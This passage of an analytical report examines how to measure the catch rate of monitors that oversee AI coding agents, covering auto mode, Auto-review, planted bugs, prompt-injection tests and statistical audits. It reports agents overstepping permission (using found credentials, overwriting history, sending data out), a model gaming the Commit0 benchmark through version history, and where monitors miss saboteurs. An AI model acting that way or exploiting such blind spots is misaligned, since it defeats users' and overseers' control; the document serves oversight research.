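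That reversal is not entirely due to planting. This version of CriticGPT made fewer but more accurate claims, which tends to lower the catch rate. It also had less training than the ChatGPT it was compared with. When McAleese and colleagues compared it with a ChatGPT trained on a similar scale, CriticGPT had higher precision and a higher catch rate on natural bugs. So training on inserted bugs did help with natural ones, but CriticGPT's lead on inserted bugs was a poor guide to the size of its lead on natural ones.

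According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), human trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases with natural bugs. This figure measures the trainers' preference, not the share of bugs caught, and OpenAI attributed it partly to CriticGPT making fewer trivial complaints and inventing fewer problems.

### Monitors tuned on synthetic agent records

Storf and colleagues tested whether the same approach works for monitors that watch agents. Their monitors were language models that read an agent's messages and tool calls, but not its private reasoning, and gave a suspicion score from 1 to 10. They generated 2,000 synthetic records, half showing covert misbehaviour, and used the full set to choose and refine the monitors' instructions. They then tested the monitors on 7,500 records of agents running real code in five environments.

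They scored monitors by partial AUROC, which here equals the average catch rate over all thresholds with a false alarm rate of at most 20%. Random guessing would score 10%. A minimal prompt scored 73.5% on the realistic records. The best combinations of prompt and model, chosen using only synthetic records, scored 85.3% or 86.6%, depending on which of two synthetic datasets the team used.

Heavier tuning on synthetic records mostly didn't help, and it sometimes made the monitors worse at judging realistic records. The synthetic records may have been too artificial. However, when the team instead tuned a monitor on 1,000 records from the realistic environments, it scored 81%, no better than the monitors tuned on synthetic records. The team tried only a limited amount of tuning in that comparison, so the result doesn't rule out this explanation.

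The result helps with choosing a monitor, but it is weak evidence about the natural catch rate. The realistic records were planted too, since the researchers had told the agents to misbehave. The researchers also left out about 49% of the runs with such instructions, because the agent hadn't completed the harmful task and they couldn't tell whether it had tried. The scores therefore cover only agents that were told to misbehave and succeeded. Storf and colleagues acknowledge that an agent scheming for its own reasons may act differently.

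The averages also hide large differences between environments. With the open model Kimi K2.6 as the monitor, the best prompt from the original pool scored 99% in one environment and 75% in another. A team couldn't tell from the pooled score which result to expect with its own agents.

### When planted defects still rank monitors correctly

A test with planted defects can give the wrong catch rate and still identify the better monitor. If one monitor catches a larger share of the defects than another in both simple and complex files, it stays ahead however the tester divides the defects between the two kinds of file, provided that its lead also holds for natural defects.

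Otherwise, which monitor catches more defects can depend on how the defects are divided between simple and complex files. Suppose a rival to the monitor in the earlier example catches 84% of defects in simple files and 60% in complex ones. The rival catches 79% of randomly planted defects, compared with the first monitor's 82%, but 67% of natural defects, compared with 62%. It is 6 points worse in simple files and 10 points better in complex ones, so the two monitors tie when complex files hold 6/(6 + 10), or 37.5%, of the defects. A buyer only needs enough evidence to tell whether the share of natural defects in complex files is above or below that figure.

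The Kimi results show that the choice of test environment can change which prompt does better. A prompt refined by hand beat an automatically optimized one by 13 points in one environment and lost to it by 9 in another.

The ranking is also unreliable if one monitor benefits from how the defects were planted. It may have trained on defects from the same source, as CriticGPT did, or it may detect signs that a defect was planted, as AFL could once it had the list of constants. Testers can also bias the ranking against a monitor by keeping only the defects it missed.

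Planted defects must also be hard enough to reveal differences between monitors. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (2023), a report on a contest between fuzzers, notes that bugs are of little use for comparing tools that all perform about equally well on them.

Natural defects don't guarantee a correct ranking either. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) gives the example of a program that reads structured data files. A crude fuzzer finds many bugs in the code that parses the files and few in the logic behind it. A list of those bugs will favour tools that are good at testing parsers, even if a different tool is better at reaching the rest of the program.

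*Magma* (2020) offers a compromise. Its benchmark puts 118 real bugs back into current versions of seven programs. The bugs have a natural form and location, and the testers know where each one is. But the collection is small and contains only bugs that somebody had already found.

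## Evidence from deployed monitors

Monitors in daily use encounter natural defects, which testers have trouble collecting any other way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, have published results from monitors that run on their own engineers' work. Anthropic has published the most results, which cover auto mode, the monitor in Claude Code.

### Four tests of auto mode

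In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs commands, while in auto mode a classifier decides whether to allow them. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, so many organizations that had no part in testing auto mode now depend on the classifier's catch rate.

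Anthropic first published results on real and synthetic actions, and Anthropic added two more tests in August 2026:

| Test set | Cases | Missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |
| Dangerous commands from a study of paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | 9% to 13% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, original classifier | not given | 12% | |
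| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, strengthened classifier | not given | 7% | |

An overeager agent tries to help but goes further than the user would allow, for example by using a credential it found. The 52 real cases came from sessions where an Anthropic employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. In the tester study, 1,053 people worked on coding tasks, and the researchers replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted its attacks into records of real coding work.

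The catch rate ranges from 83% to 94% across rows, which differ in the kind of harm, the classifier version and how people chose the cases.

The kind of harm probably explains much of the gap between the first two rows. Anthropic tested the same version of the classifier on both sets, and the gap is too large to be chance. Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which doesn't authorize overwriting the branch's history. This mistake is probably less common when an agent tries to send secrets to a stranger, because such attempts rarely come with anything that looks like permission.

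Results from the classifier's two stages fit this explanation. The fast first stage flagged 93.4% of the overeager actions and 98.2% of the synthetic data leaks. The slower second stage then let through 11% of the flagged overeager actions but only 4% of the flagged leaks. If consent is the difficulty, the catch rate should also depend on how developers talk to their agents, and should be lower in a team that gives vague instructions and has often approved similar actions.

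But the first set was real and the second synthetic, so the kind of harm isn't the only difference between them.

Apollo's results are the best evidence on how a classifier's version affects its catch rate, because the attacks stayed comparable while the classifier changed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then retested it, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. On those, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. From a starting miss rate of 12%, this gives a new miss rate of 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%, or about 8%. An update can therefore change a catch rate by several percentage points, and it can miss some attacks the old version caught even when it catches more overall.

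Anthropic warns that these attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that the 7% should not be read as the miss rate on real traffic. The 7% isn't a safe upper limit either, because the real overeager actions have the highest miss rate in the table, even though the attacks were built to find the classifier's weaknesses.

### How the choice of cases affects the rate

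The 52 real cases include only actions that somebody noticed. The tester study shows how much this can matter, because the researchers knew about every dangerous command, including the ones that people approved:

| | Commands | Blocked by auto mode | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers blocked | 143 | 137 | 4% |
| Testers approved | 910 | 800 | 12% |
| All | 1,053 | 937 | 11% |

The commands people overlooked were also harder for auto mode's classifier to catch. A test set of only the commands people caught would have put its miss rate at 4% instead of 11%. If overeager actions follow the same pattern, auto mode misses more than 17% of those nobody noticed.

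Anthropic also used the 52 cases during development to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read. This is another reason to think 17% may be too low.

With only 52 cases, the difference between 17% and 11% could be chance. The 11% is less certain than its interval suggests, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the testers saw. If a few dozen commands made up all 1,053 trials, the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked.

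### Comparing sessions in production

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

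Auto mode does better here, but by less than one would expect from the tester study. The testers let through 86.4% of dangerous commands, nearly eight times auto mode's 11%. If the agents in both groups of sessions had attempted harm equally often, and users had been as careless as the testers, only about 0.8% of the auto mode sessions would have contained serious harm.

The shortfall may arise because real users guard their own projects better than paid testers guard a practice environment. Auto mode may also miss more in production than it did in the study, or people may choose it for longer and riskier work. The sessions come only from flagged traffic, so both groups exclude any harm that the safety systems missed. The comparison supports using auto mode, but it doesn't yield a catch rate.

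### Auto-review: approvals and catches

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does most of its work in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. When Codex asks to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent called Auto-review can approve or refuse the request. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved, and refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour.

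Auto-review's 99.1% approval rate contains almost no information about its catch rate. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 real requests are dangerous and that Auto-review refuses nine of them. If it approved all ten instead, its approval rate would rise only from 99.1% to 99.19%. OpenAI uses the figure to measure convenience and tests safety on synthetic cases, because its real traffic contains too few dangerous requests.

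We can't treat the remaining 0.9% as an exact false alarm rate either, because it assumes that the staff's approvals were correct. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so some of Auto-review's refusals may have been right.

Auto-review's catch rate also depends on which harms the testers count. In prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in a file or web page to take over the agent. Auto-review caught 99.3% of synthetic injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When the team also counted destructive deletions and tampering with data, the catch rate fell to 90.2%. If these added harms made up half of the cases, Auto-review caught about 81% of them, and if they made up a quarter, about 63%. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and that the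 researchers often agreed. So part of the drop comes from disagreement about what counts as harm.

In a third safety test, Auto-review had a catch rate of 96.1%, but the test counts a session as caught if Auto-review would refuse at least one action in it. A monitor that refused only 66% of harmful requests would score about the same on sessions with three such requests each, if its verdicts were independent. A company that needs to stop the first harmful action shouldn't rely on the 96.1% figure.

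Cursor has a monitor, also called Auto-review, and divides its tests in a similar way. Gomes and McPeak describe 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of staff sessions, plus synthetic cases of the worst behaviour, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. They ran cases repeatedly to look for unstable verdicts, such as six approvals and four refusals of the same action. In a single run, such a case would count as a catch or a miss by chance. Cursor reports that its monitor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but gives no catch rate.

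### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each, on Claude Code and Codex. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of how well the monitor works, because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the agents almost never attempted anything harmful for it to catch.

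The results for Codex are more informative. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time (42 of 720 attempts) with Auto-review, a reduction of 69%. OpenAI's own figure for the share of injections Auto-review stopped was 99.3%. The two percentages measure different things, since Codex's two modes also differ in their sandbox and many of the attacks came through a browser. OpenAI had also released a newer Auto-review by the time Anthropic published. Still, a buyer who relied on OpenAI's figure might have expected fewer successful attacks.

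Two independent studies, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) and *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026), found that much more harm got past auto mode on deliberately difficult tasks, though the second used a different model as the classifier.

### When an agent writes the code

In a controlled test, OpenAI's code reviewer caught fewer known bugs in Codex's code than in human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues took issues that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, then measured how many the newer reviewer found with different amounts of computation. Reducing the computation hurt its performance more on Codex's code than on human-written code.

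In daily use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. The reviewer may be wrong more often about Codex's code, or people may be less inclined to fix code they didn't write.

Trębacz and colleagues compared how often the reviewer raised useful issues in each kind of code and concluded that it remains similarly effective, though they acknowledged that the two kinds of pull request may differ. The comparison only weakly supports that conclusion, because the share of comments that pull request authors act on reflects precision rather than catch rate. The researchers' test on known bugs also suggests that the catch rate is lower.

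Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so the model may miss a bug in review that it also missed while writing the code. In that case, a reviewer from another company might not show the same gap. Alternatively, Codex may avoid the easy bugs that people make and leave only hard ones, which would lower any reviewer's catch rate. Running another company's reviewer on the same issues would help distinguish these explanations.

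Any gap between a reviewer's catch rates on human-written and agent-written code matters more as agents write more of the code. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of the defects in human-written code and 60% in agent-written code. If the share of defects that come from agents grows from 20% to 80%, the overall catch rate falls from 68% to 62%.

A high catch rate on OpenAI's list of known bugs shows only that the new reviewer can find what the old one found.

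Agent-written code may make this problem worse, because people leave much of the reviewing to other agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counts 39,122 review comments on agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, of which people wrote 28%. More than a third of the human comments were instructions to the agent or automation messages, so direct human review made up about 18% of the total. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), AI reviewers offered 88,011 code suggestions and people offered 25,673.

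People may look harder at AI-generated code when they do review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-generated pull requests get no review at all. Lists of known bugs in agent-written code are therefore likely to come increasingly from AI reviewers, and a monitor's catch rate on such a list partly measures its agreement with those reviewers.

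### When the agent changes

A team that watches an agent's actions can change the mix of misbehaviour by switching to a different model. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, describe a monitor at Meta that checks a coding agent every few steps and sends it corrections. They sorted misbehaviour into four kinds and used language models to look for each kind in developers' real sessions. The first two columns of figures give the share of sessions with each kind of misbehaviour, and the last two give its share of all the misbehaviour detected:

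| Misbehaviour | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Share of mix, Sonnet | Share of mix, Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored instructions | 18.7% | 13.2% | 49% | 40% |
| Unrequested changes | 6.6% | 5.2% | 17% | 16% |
| Endless loops | 2.2% | 3.6% | 6% | 11% |
| Failed tool calls | 11.0% | 11.1% | 29% | 34% |

The company and its coding tool were the same for both models. Opus 4.5 followed instructions better than the other model but got stuck in loops more often. The rate of failed tool calls changed only slightly, and that is the only difference that could easily be due to chance.

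To see how this affects a catch rate, suppose a monitor catches 50% of ignored instructions, 60% of unrequested changes, 95% of loops and 90% of failed tool calls. Its overall catch rate would be 66% with Sonnet and 70% with Opus, so after a switch from Sonnet to Opus it would appear to have improved although nobody had changed it. The difference is modest, but the two models come from the same company and generation.

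The table counts only what the classifiers detected. Nanda and colleagues chose classifiers with at least 80% precision, but don't report what share of misbehaviour the classifiers catch. If the classifiers recognize one model's failures more easily than the other's, that accounts for some of the difference between the models in the table. Developers may also have given the two models different kinds of work. Nanda and colleagues warn that their categories and results may not hold outside Meta, because they derived the categories from sessions that Meta's developers had disliked.

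The study also shows why monitors should be evaluated with some measure that doesn't depend on their own detections. An AI judge found that agents recovered in 91% of the sessions where Wink intervened once. But in a 15-day experiment that divided live traffic into two equal groups, 5.07% of tool calls failed with Wink and 5.29% failed without it. We would expect a smaller effect in the experiment because it includes sessions where Wink never intervened, but its result is much closer to what the company gains from the monitor.

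### The same monitor under different policies

Each organization that installs auto mode starts with a strict default policy. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier treats only the working directory and the remote repositories already linked to the project as trusted. It blocks a push to the company's other repositories or an upload to the team's cloud storage until someone lists the destination as trusted. Companies can also name their production systems and sensitive data, add rules about what to block, and make exceptions. They write these settings in plain English, and the classifier receives them along with the request.

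Trusting more destinations can lower auto mode's catch rate. Suppose agents attempt 100 actions that break the default policy, and auto mode catches 88 of them. Forty of the catches are uploads to the company's own storage. Once the company lists that storage as trusted, those 40 uploads no longer break the policy. Auto mode now catches 48 of the remaining 60 actions, so its catch rate falls from 88% to 80%, even though it misses the same 12 actions as before.

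A policy can also change the monitor's behaviour in ways its owner didn't intend. If a company writes its own list of blocked actions and forgets to include the built-in list, the company's list replaces the built-in one. A developer's personal exceptions can override some of the company's rules, so two colleagues on the same project may have monitors with different catch rates. Anthropic's published rates don't cover these variations. They come from test cases it chose, and the real cases among them involved its own staff.

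Enterprises can likewise replace part of the Codex monitor's policy with their own, according to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*. At Cursor, Gomes and McPeak had to relabel their test cases or rebuild the test set whenever they changed the categories of behaviour the monitor should recognize. A customer who rewrites the policy faces the same work without access to the vendor's test cases.

### Defects nobody found and results nobody published

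A company can record a monitor's miss only if somebody notices it later. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI has seen fewer merged pull requests that later needed a bug fix. This is some evidence about missed defects, but they give no figures, and bugs can stay hidden for years. Harmful actions by an agent may be even harder to discover, because nobody has a reason to look if, for example, the agent copies a file to an outside server and nothing else goes wrong.

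Most of the published figures come from the companies that build the monitors, and the real cases come largely from their employees. These companies can adjust a monitor when it fails on their own code, and their staff know how to configure it, so their catch rates are probably higher than an ordinary customer's. Nobody has published the data to check this. Organizations have little reason to publish bad results, and they have no results to publish if they never look for misses.

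Anthropic names four companies that run auto mode in production, but gives a figure about the monitor's decisions for only one. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a blocked action, which Anthropic calls evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that number. Among Anthropic's staff, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include at least one false alarm.

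## Measuring across many codebases and checking locally

A vendor can measure a monitor's catch rate on one codebase more precisely by testing it on more defects there. If the monitor catches 155 of 200 known defects, the margin of sampling error is about 6 percentage points either way. If it catches 775 of 1,000, the margin is less than 3 points. But that margin applies only to the codebase tested. Estimating how much catch rates differ between codebases requires testing on more than one, however many defects the first contains.

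Defects in one codebase have a lot in common because the same people wrote much of the code, using the same frameworks and conventions. A monitor that doesn't recognize the company's own permission function, for example, may miss dozens of defects for that one reason. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, found the same problem with a different measure, how soon developers change code after merging it. They followed 854,139 lines in 215 repositories and compared, among other things, human code with code from Devin, an autonomous coding agent. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner. When they accounted for lines in the same repository tending to change together, only 3 did, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

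### The random-effects model

Statisticians handle this with a random-effects model, the simplest of the hierarchical models that Andrew Gelman prefers for generalizing to new settings. It treats each codebase's catch rate as a draw from a population of catch rates:

logit(catch rate in codebase i) = μ + uᵢ.

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and using it keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%. μ is the average over all codebases of this sort. uᵢ is codebase i's departure from that average. The model assumes these departures follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, so τ² is the between-codebase variance.

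Suppose a vendor has tested a monitor on six codebases:

| Codebase | Catch rate | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 2.44 |
| B | 85% | 1.73 |
| C | 80% | 1.39 |
| D | 74% | 1.05 |
| E | 60% | 0.41 |
| F | 55% | 0.20 |

The logits average 1.20, which corresponds to a catch rate of about 77%, and their standard deviation is 0.84. Two different intervals follow from these figures. A confidence interval shows where the average over all such codebases probably lies:

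1.20 ± 2.57 × 0.84 × √(1/6), or 58% to 89%.

A prediction interval shows where the catch rate on one new codebase probably lies:

1.20 ± 2.57 × 0.84 × √(1 + 1/6), or 24% to 97%.

(The multiplier is 2.57, not the usual 1.96, because six codebases give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.)

A company about to install the monitor on a seventh codebase needs the prediction interval. Under this model, the monitor has about a one in five chance of catching less than 60% of the defects there. Testing on more codebases would help little. With 100 codebases and the same average and spread, the confidence interval would shrink to between 74% and 80%, but the prediction interval would still run from 38% to 95%, because the catch rate really does vary between codebases.

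A vendor that can label only a few defects should draw them from many codebases. With this much variation, 100 defects from ten codebases give a much more precise estimate of the average than 1,000 defects from one, with a standard error of about 0.36 rather than 0.84 on the logit scale. Using several codebases also lets the vendor estimate τ, which is impossible with only one.

### What the example leaves out

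The calculation treats each of the six rates as exact. If each rate were measured on 50 defects, sampling error would account for about a fifth of the variance in the logits. Removing it would narrow the prediction interval slightly, to roughly 28–97%.

A more serious simplification is assuming that the seventh codebase comes from the same population as the other six. If the vendor tested on popular open-source web projects and the customer writes pacemaker firmware, the interval doesn't apply, and the six results don't indicate how far outside it the customer's rate could be. Six results are also too few to check whether the departures follow a bell curve.

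Vendors could narrow the interval by working out what the catch rate depends on. If it depended mostly on how many files a typical change touches, adding that feature to the model would reduce τ, and a customer could look up the prediction for codebases like its own. But with six codebases, almost any feature can appear by chance to explain the differences, so a vendor would need dozens to try this seriously.

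Some studies report variation between projects as I², the share of the observed variation that sampling error can't explain. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Xia and Miller of how long code survives, which found an I² of 100%. I² rises with the amount of data per project, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that projects differ widely. For the same six catch rates, I² would be about 81% if each came from 50 defects and about 99% if each came from 1,000. A buyer would learn more from τ or the prediction interval.

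### How many local defects an audit needs

The prediction interval is so wide that a handful of local results can outweigh the vendor's. If a team combines the vendor's six results with its own, and the monitor catches about 60% of the local defects, the first five local defects carry roughly as much weight as all the vendor's results. After 20 local defects, the team's own data carry about four-fifths of the weight.

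Suppose the team has 30 known defects and the monitor catches all of them. That supports a catch rate of at least about 90%. If the true rate were 90%, the chance of catching all 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, and with a lower rate it would be smaller still. The supported rate drops quickly with each miss:

| Caught out of 30 | Measured rate | Rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | at least 90% |
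| 29 | 97% | at least 85% |
| 27 | 90% | at least 76% |
| 24 | 80% | at least 64% |

The monitor has to catch 59 out of 59 to support a rate of at least 95%, and 299 out of 299 to support one of at least 99%. Most local audits therefore can't support a safety argument that needs 99%.

These figures hold only if the 30 defects are typical of the codebase. A bug tracker contains only the defects somebody noticed, and planted defects can be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. The best way to get typical defects is to pick changes at random and read them all carefully. If 0.5% of changes are defective, a team would have to read about 6,000 changes on average to find 30 defects, and about 7,900 to be 95% sure of finding that many. At ten minutes per change, reading 6,000 changes would take 1,000 hours.

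### Choosing which unflagged changes to read

People already look at the flagged changes, so the audit can concentrate on the rest. The monitor in the first section's two-by-two table caught 775 defects and missed 225 among 97,245 unflagged changes. If the team reads 3,000 of these at random, it will find about seven of the missed defects. Scaling up from seven gives the right answer on average, but with so few defects found, the catch rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 93%.

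The monitor's suspicion scores can make this search more efficient. Suppose the 5,000 unflagged changes with the highest scores contain 210 of the missed defects, and the other 92,245 contain 15. The team reads 1,500 changes from each group and scales up each group's count separately. The typical error in the estimated number of misses falls from about 85 to about 37. Without the scores, reducing the error that much would take roughly five times as much reading.

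Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a refined version of this idea at Amazon. They divided the items into groups, then chose items within each group with a probability that depended on the model's score. They weighted each chosen item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item with a 1 in 60 chance counted as 60 items. On a company dataset of 342,035 items with an error rate of 0.44%, 500 labels chosen this way were as useful as about 3,200 random ones. Grouping alone improved efficiency by a factor of 2.6, and choosing by score alone improved it by a factor of 4.2.

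The gain isn't guaranteed. On a small breast cancer dataset, choosing by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, though the combined method still did better. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that the combination helps only under certain conditions, which fail if the scores direct sampling too far from the actual errors. They estimated the overall error rate, whereas a catch rate depends only on errors among defective items.

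A further problem for a safety argument is that finding no defects doesn't rule out a low catch rate. In the example, the team will usually find none among the 1,500 low-scoring changes it reads. That result is still compatible with a defect rate of 0.2% in this group, which would mean about 184 missed defects instead of 15. The team therefore can't rule out a catch rate of about 66%, which is no better than the lower limit from random reading. The scores make the estimate more accurate on average, but a defect with a very low score is as hard to find as before, and a competent saboteur would try to produce such defects.

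The score should only decide which changes people read. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which describes how an online platform estimates the share of content that breaks its rules, uses the risk score to choose samples but never as a label. Reviewers shouldn't see the score. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, advise that people who check an automated scanner's results should not know its verdicts and should check a sample of what it passed as well as what it flagged. For a subjective question, such as whether an agent exceeded its instructions, they recommend several reviewers, because one person's judgement isn't a reliable standard.

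### A few human labels and many model labels

An AI reviewer can read all 97,245 unflagged changes in an afternoon, but its verdicts contain errors of their own. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct the average of a large set of model labels:

estimated defective share = share the model calls defective among all items + average of (human label − model label) among the items that people checked.

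A label is 1 for defective and 0 for sound. The first term is precise but may be biased, and the second estimates the bias. If people check a random sample, the result is right on average no matter how bad the model is.

An AI reviewer reads all 5,000 high-scoring unflagged changes from the earlier example and calls 300 of them, or 6%, defective. People then check a random 500. In this sample, the AI reviewer calls 33 changes defective and people call 24 defective, so the correction is (24 − 33)/500, or −1.8 percentage points. The estimate is 6% − 1.8% = 4.2%, or 210 missed defects. The human labels alone would give 24 out of 500, or 4.8%, which is 240 missed defects. That is too high because the sample happens to contain more suspicious changes than average. The AI reviewer calls 6.6% of the sample defective, compared with 6% of all 5,000 changes.

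The gain depends on how often the model and the people disagree. If they disagreed on 11 of the 500 changes, the margin of error would fall from about 89 missed defects to about 61, as if people had checked about twice as many changes.

The method works less well where defects are very rare. Among the 92,245 low-scoring changes, which contain 15 real defects, a model that wrongly flags 1% of sound code would raise more than 900 false alarms. Disagreements would be far more common than defects, so the correction would add more noise than the model's labels removed, and the team would do better with the human labels alone. Some versions of the method reduce the weight of the model's labels when they don't help, but these versions don't help the team find the 15 defects any faster.

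*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), a study of add-on skills for AI agents that become risky in combination, shows how far uncorrected machine labels can mislead. Automatic rules gave a raw rate of 22.25%, but an audit of 200 cases lowered the estimate to at most 6.78%. Two language models had also judged the 200 cases. The human auditor agreed with them in all 159 cases where they agreed with each other, and the other 41 cases split 23 to 18. It therefore makes sense to spend most of the human effort on cases where models disagree. However, 159 agreements without an error are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 2%, which is a lot when defects are rarer than that. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly divides items by the AI judge's confidence before combining its labels with human ones.

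### Estimating the defects that nobody found

Human reviewers make mistakes, though we have assumed so far that they don't. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals that they can't all see, and they solve it with capture-recapture, which compares two incomplete counts.

Suppose a monitor finds 40 real defects in a month's changes. Human reviewers read the same changes without seeing its alerts and find 30, of which 24 are also on the monitor's list. The monitor caught 24 of the reviewers' 30 defects, or 80%. If it caught 80% of all defects, then its 40 catches imply a total of

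40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Together, the two lists contain 46 different defects, so about four remain undiscovered. The reviewers' list has only 30 defects, so the 95% interval for the catch rate is wide, from about 61% to 92%.

This calculation assumes that the monitor is as likely to catch a defect the reviewers missed as one they found. That is rarely true, because some defects are hard for both to find. Suppose the month's changes contained another 30 defects too obscure for the monitor or the reviewers to find. The two lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 80%, but the true catch rate would be 40 out of 80, or 50%.

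Even a partial blind spot can distort the estimate. Suppose half of 100 defects are obvious and half are obscure. The monitor catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the obscure ones, while the reviewers catch 80% and 10%. The monitor's true catch rate is 60%, but it catches about 83% of the defects on the reviewers' list, because most of those are obvious. If the team can tell the two kinds apart, it can calculate the catch rate separately for each and get the right answer, though here it would have only about five obscure defects to work with.

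The overlap can also be too small, because reviewers who know which files the monitor handles well might skip them. If reviewers can see the monitor's alerts, the overlap will be too large.

A second AI model is a poor substitute for the human reviewers because it is likely to miss the same defects as the monitor. In the PROBE experiments, repositories that were hard for one model were mostly hard for the others. A better second list comes from a source that finds defects by other means, such as crashes in production, customer complaints or a fuzzer. With three lists, a team can also check whether any two overlap more than expected, but the team still has no evidence about defects missing from all three.

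### Searching for unfamiliar misbehaviour

One way to reduce shared blind spots is to look for behaviour that nobody has thought to list. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that does this for coding agents. A language model first summarizes each of the agent's actions without project details, for example as a search for a function definition. The tool then places similar summaries close together on a map and highlights areas where one group of sessions has many more actions than the others. The groups might be sessions from different models on the same tasks. A person reads actions from the highlighted areas and decides whether anything is wrong.

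In one test, the tool highlighted a cluster of actions in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 read a project's version history. The tasks came from Commit0, a benchmark that asks agents to rewrite deleted code, and the history still contained the original code. After the benchmark's maintainers removed it, the model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. Zhong and colleagues also asked a language model to judge a similar action from another benchmark. It labeled the action routine and changed its verdict only after they gave it a report of the problem.

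They measured how many actions a person has to read before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehaviour:

| Test | With Hodoscope | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| iQuest on SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

That is a 6- to 23-fold reduction. But the tool needs a comparison group, and it helps little if the misbehaviour is equally common in every group. A company that runs one agent on one codebase would have to compare different periods or kinds of task. An action an agent takes only once may not form a visible cluster, and serious sabotage could easily be that rare.

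The saving also applies only to finding a first example, not to measuring a catch rate. The tool picks distinctive actions on purpose, so a team can't estimate the total number of harmful actions from what it finds. The team can still add the harmful actions it finds to its test cases and run the monitor on them. For rare and serious events, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends a search designed above all to avoid misses, since people can easily check a few extra false alarms by hand.

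### What official guidance asks for

In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. This distinction is close to the one between a tested codebase and a new one. NIST compared 22 language models on three benchmarks. The uncertainty intervals were wider for generalized accuracy, and some pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy did not differ significantly in generalized accuracy. NIST asks evaluators to state which they are reporting.

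It also recommends mixed models, which are in the same family as the random-effects model, but it applies them to questions. If a monitor's vendor applied the method to defects from a single codebase, it would get a catch rate for further defects like those in that codebase. The vendor would have to add codebases as a second level in the model to get an interval for a new customer.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act, requires model evaluations to have external validity, meaning the results must be good enough to stand in for behaviour outside the test. A company can show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real use, and how diverse it is. Under the code, monitoring a model's outputs is a safety measure, and companies must test how well such measures work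 and how likely they are to become less effective.

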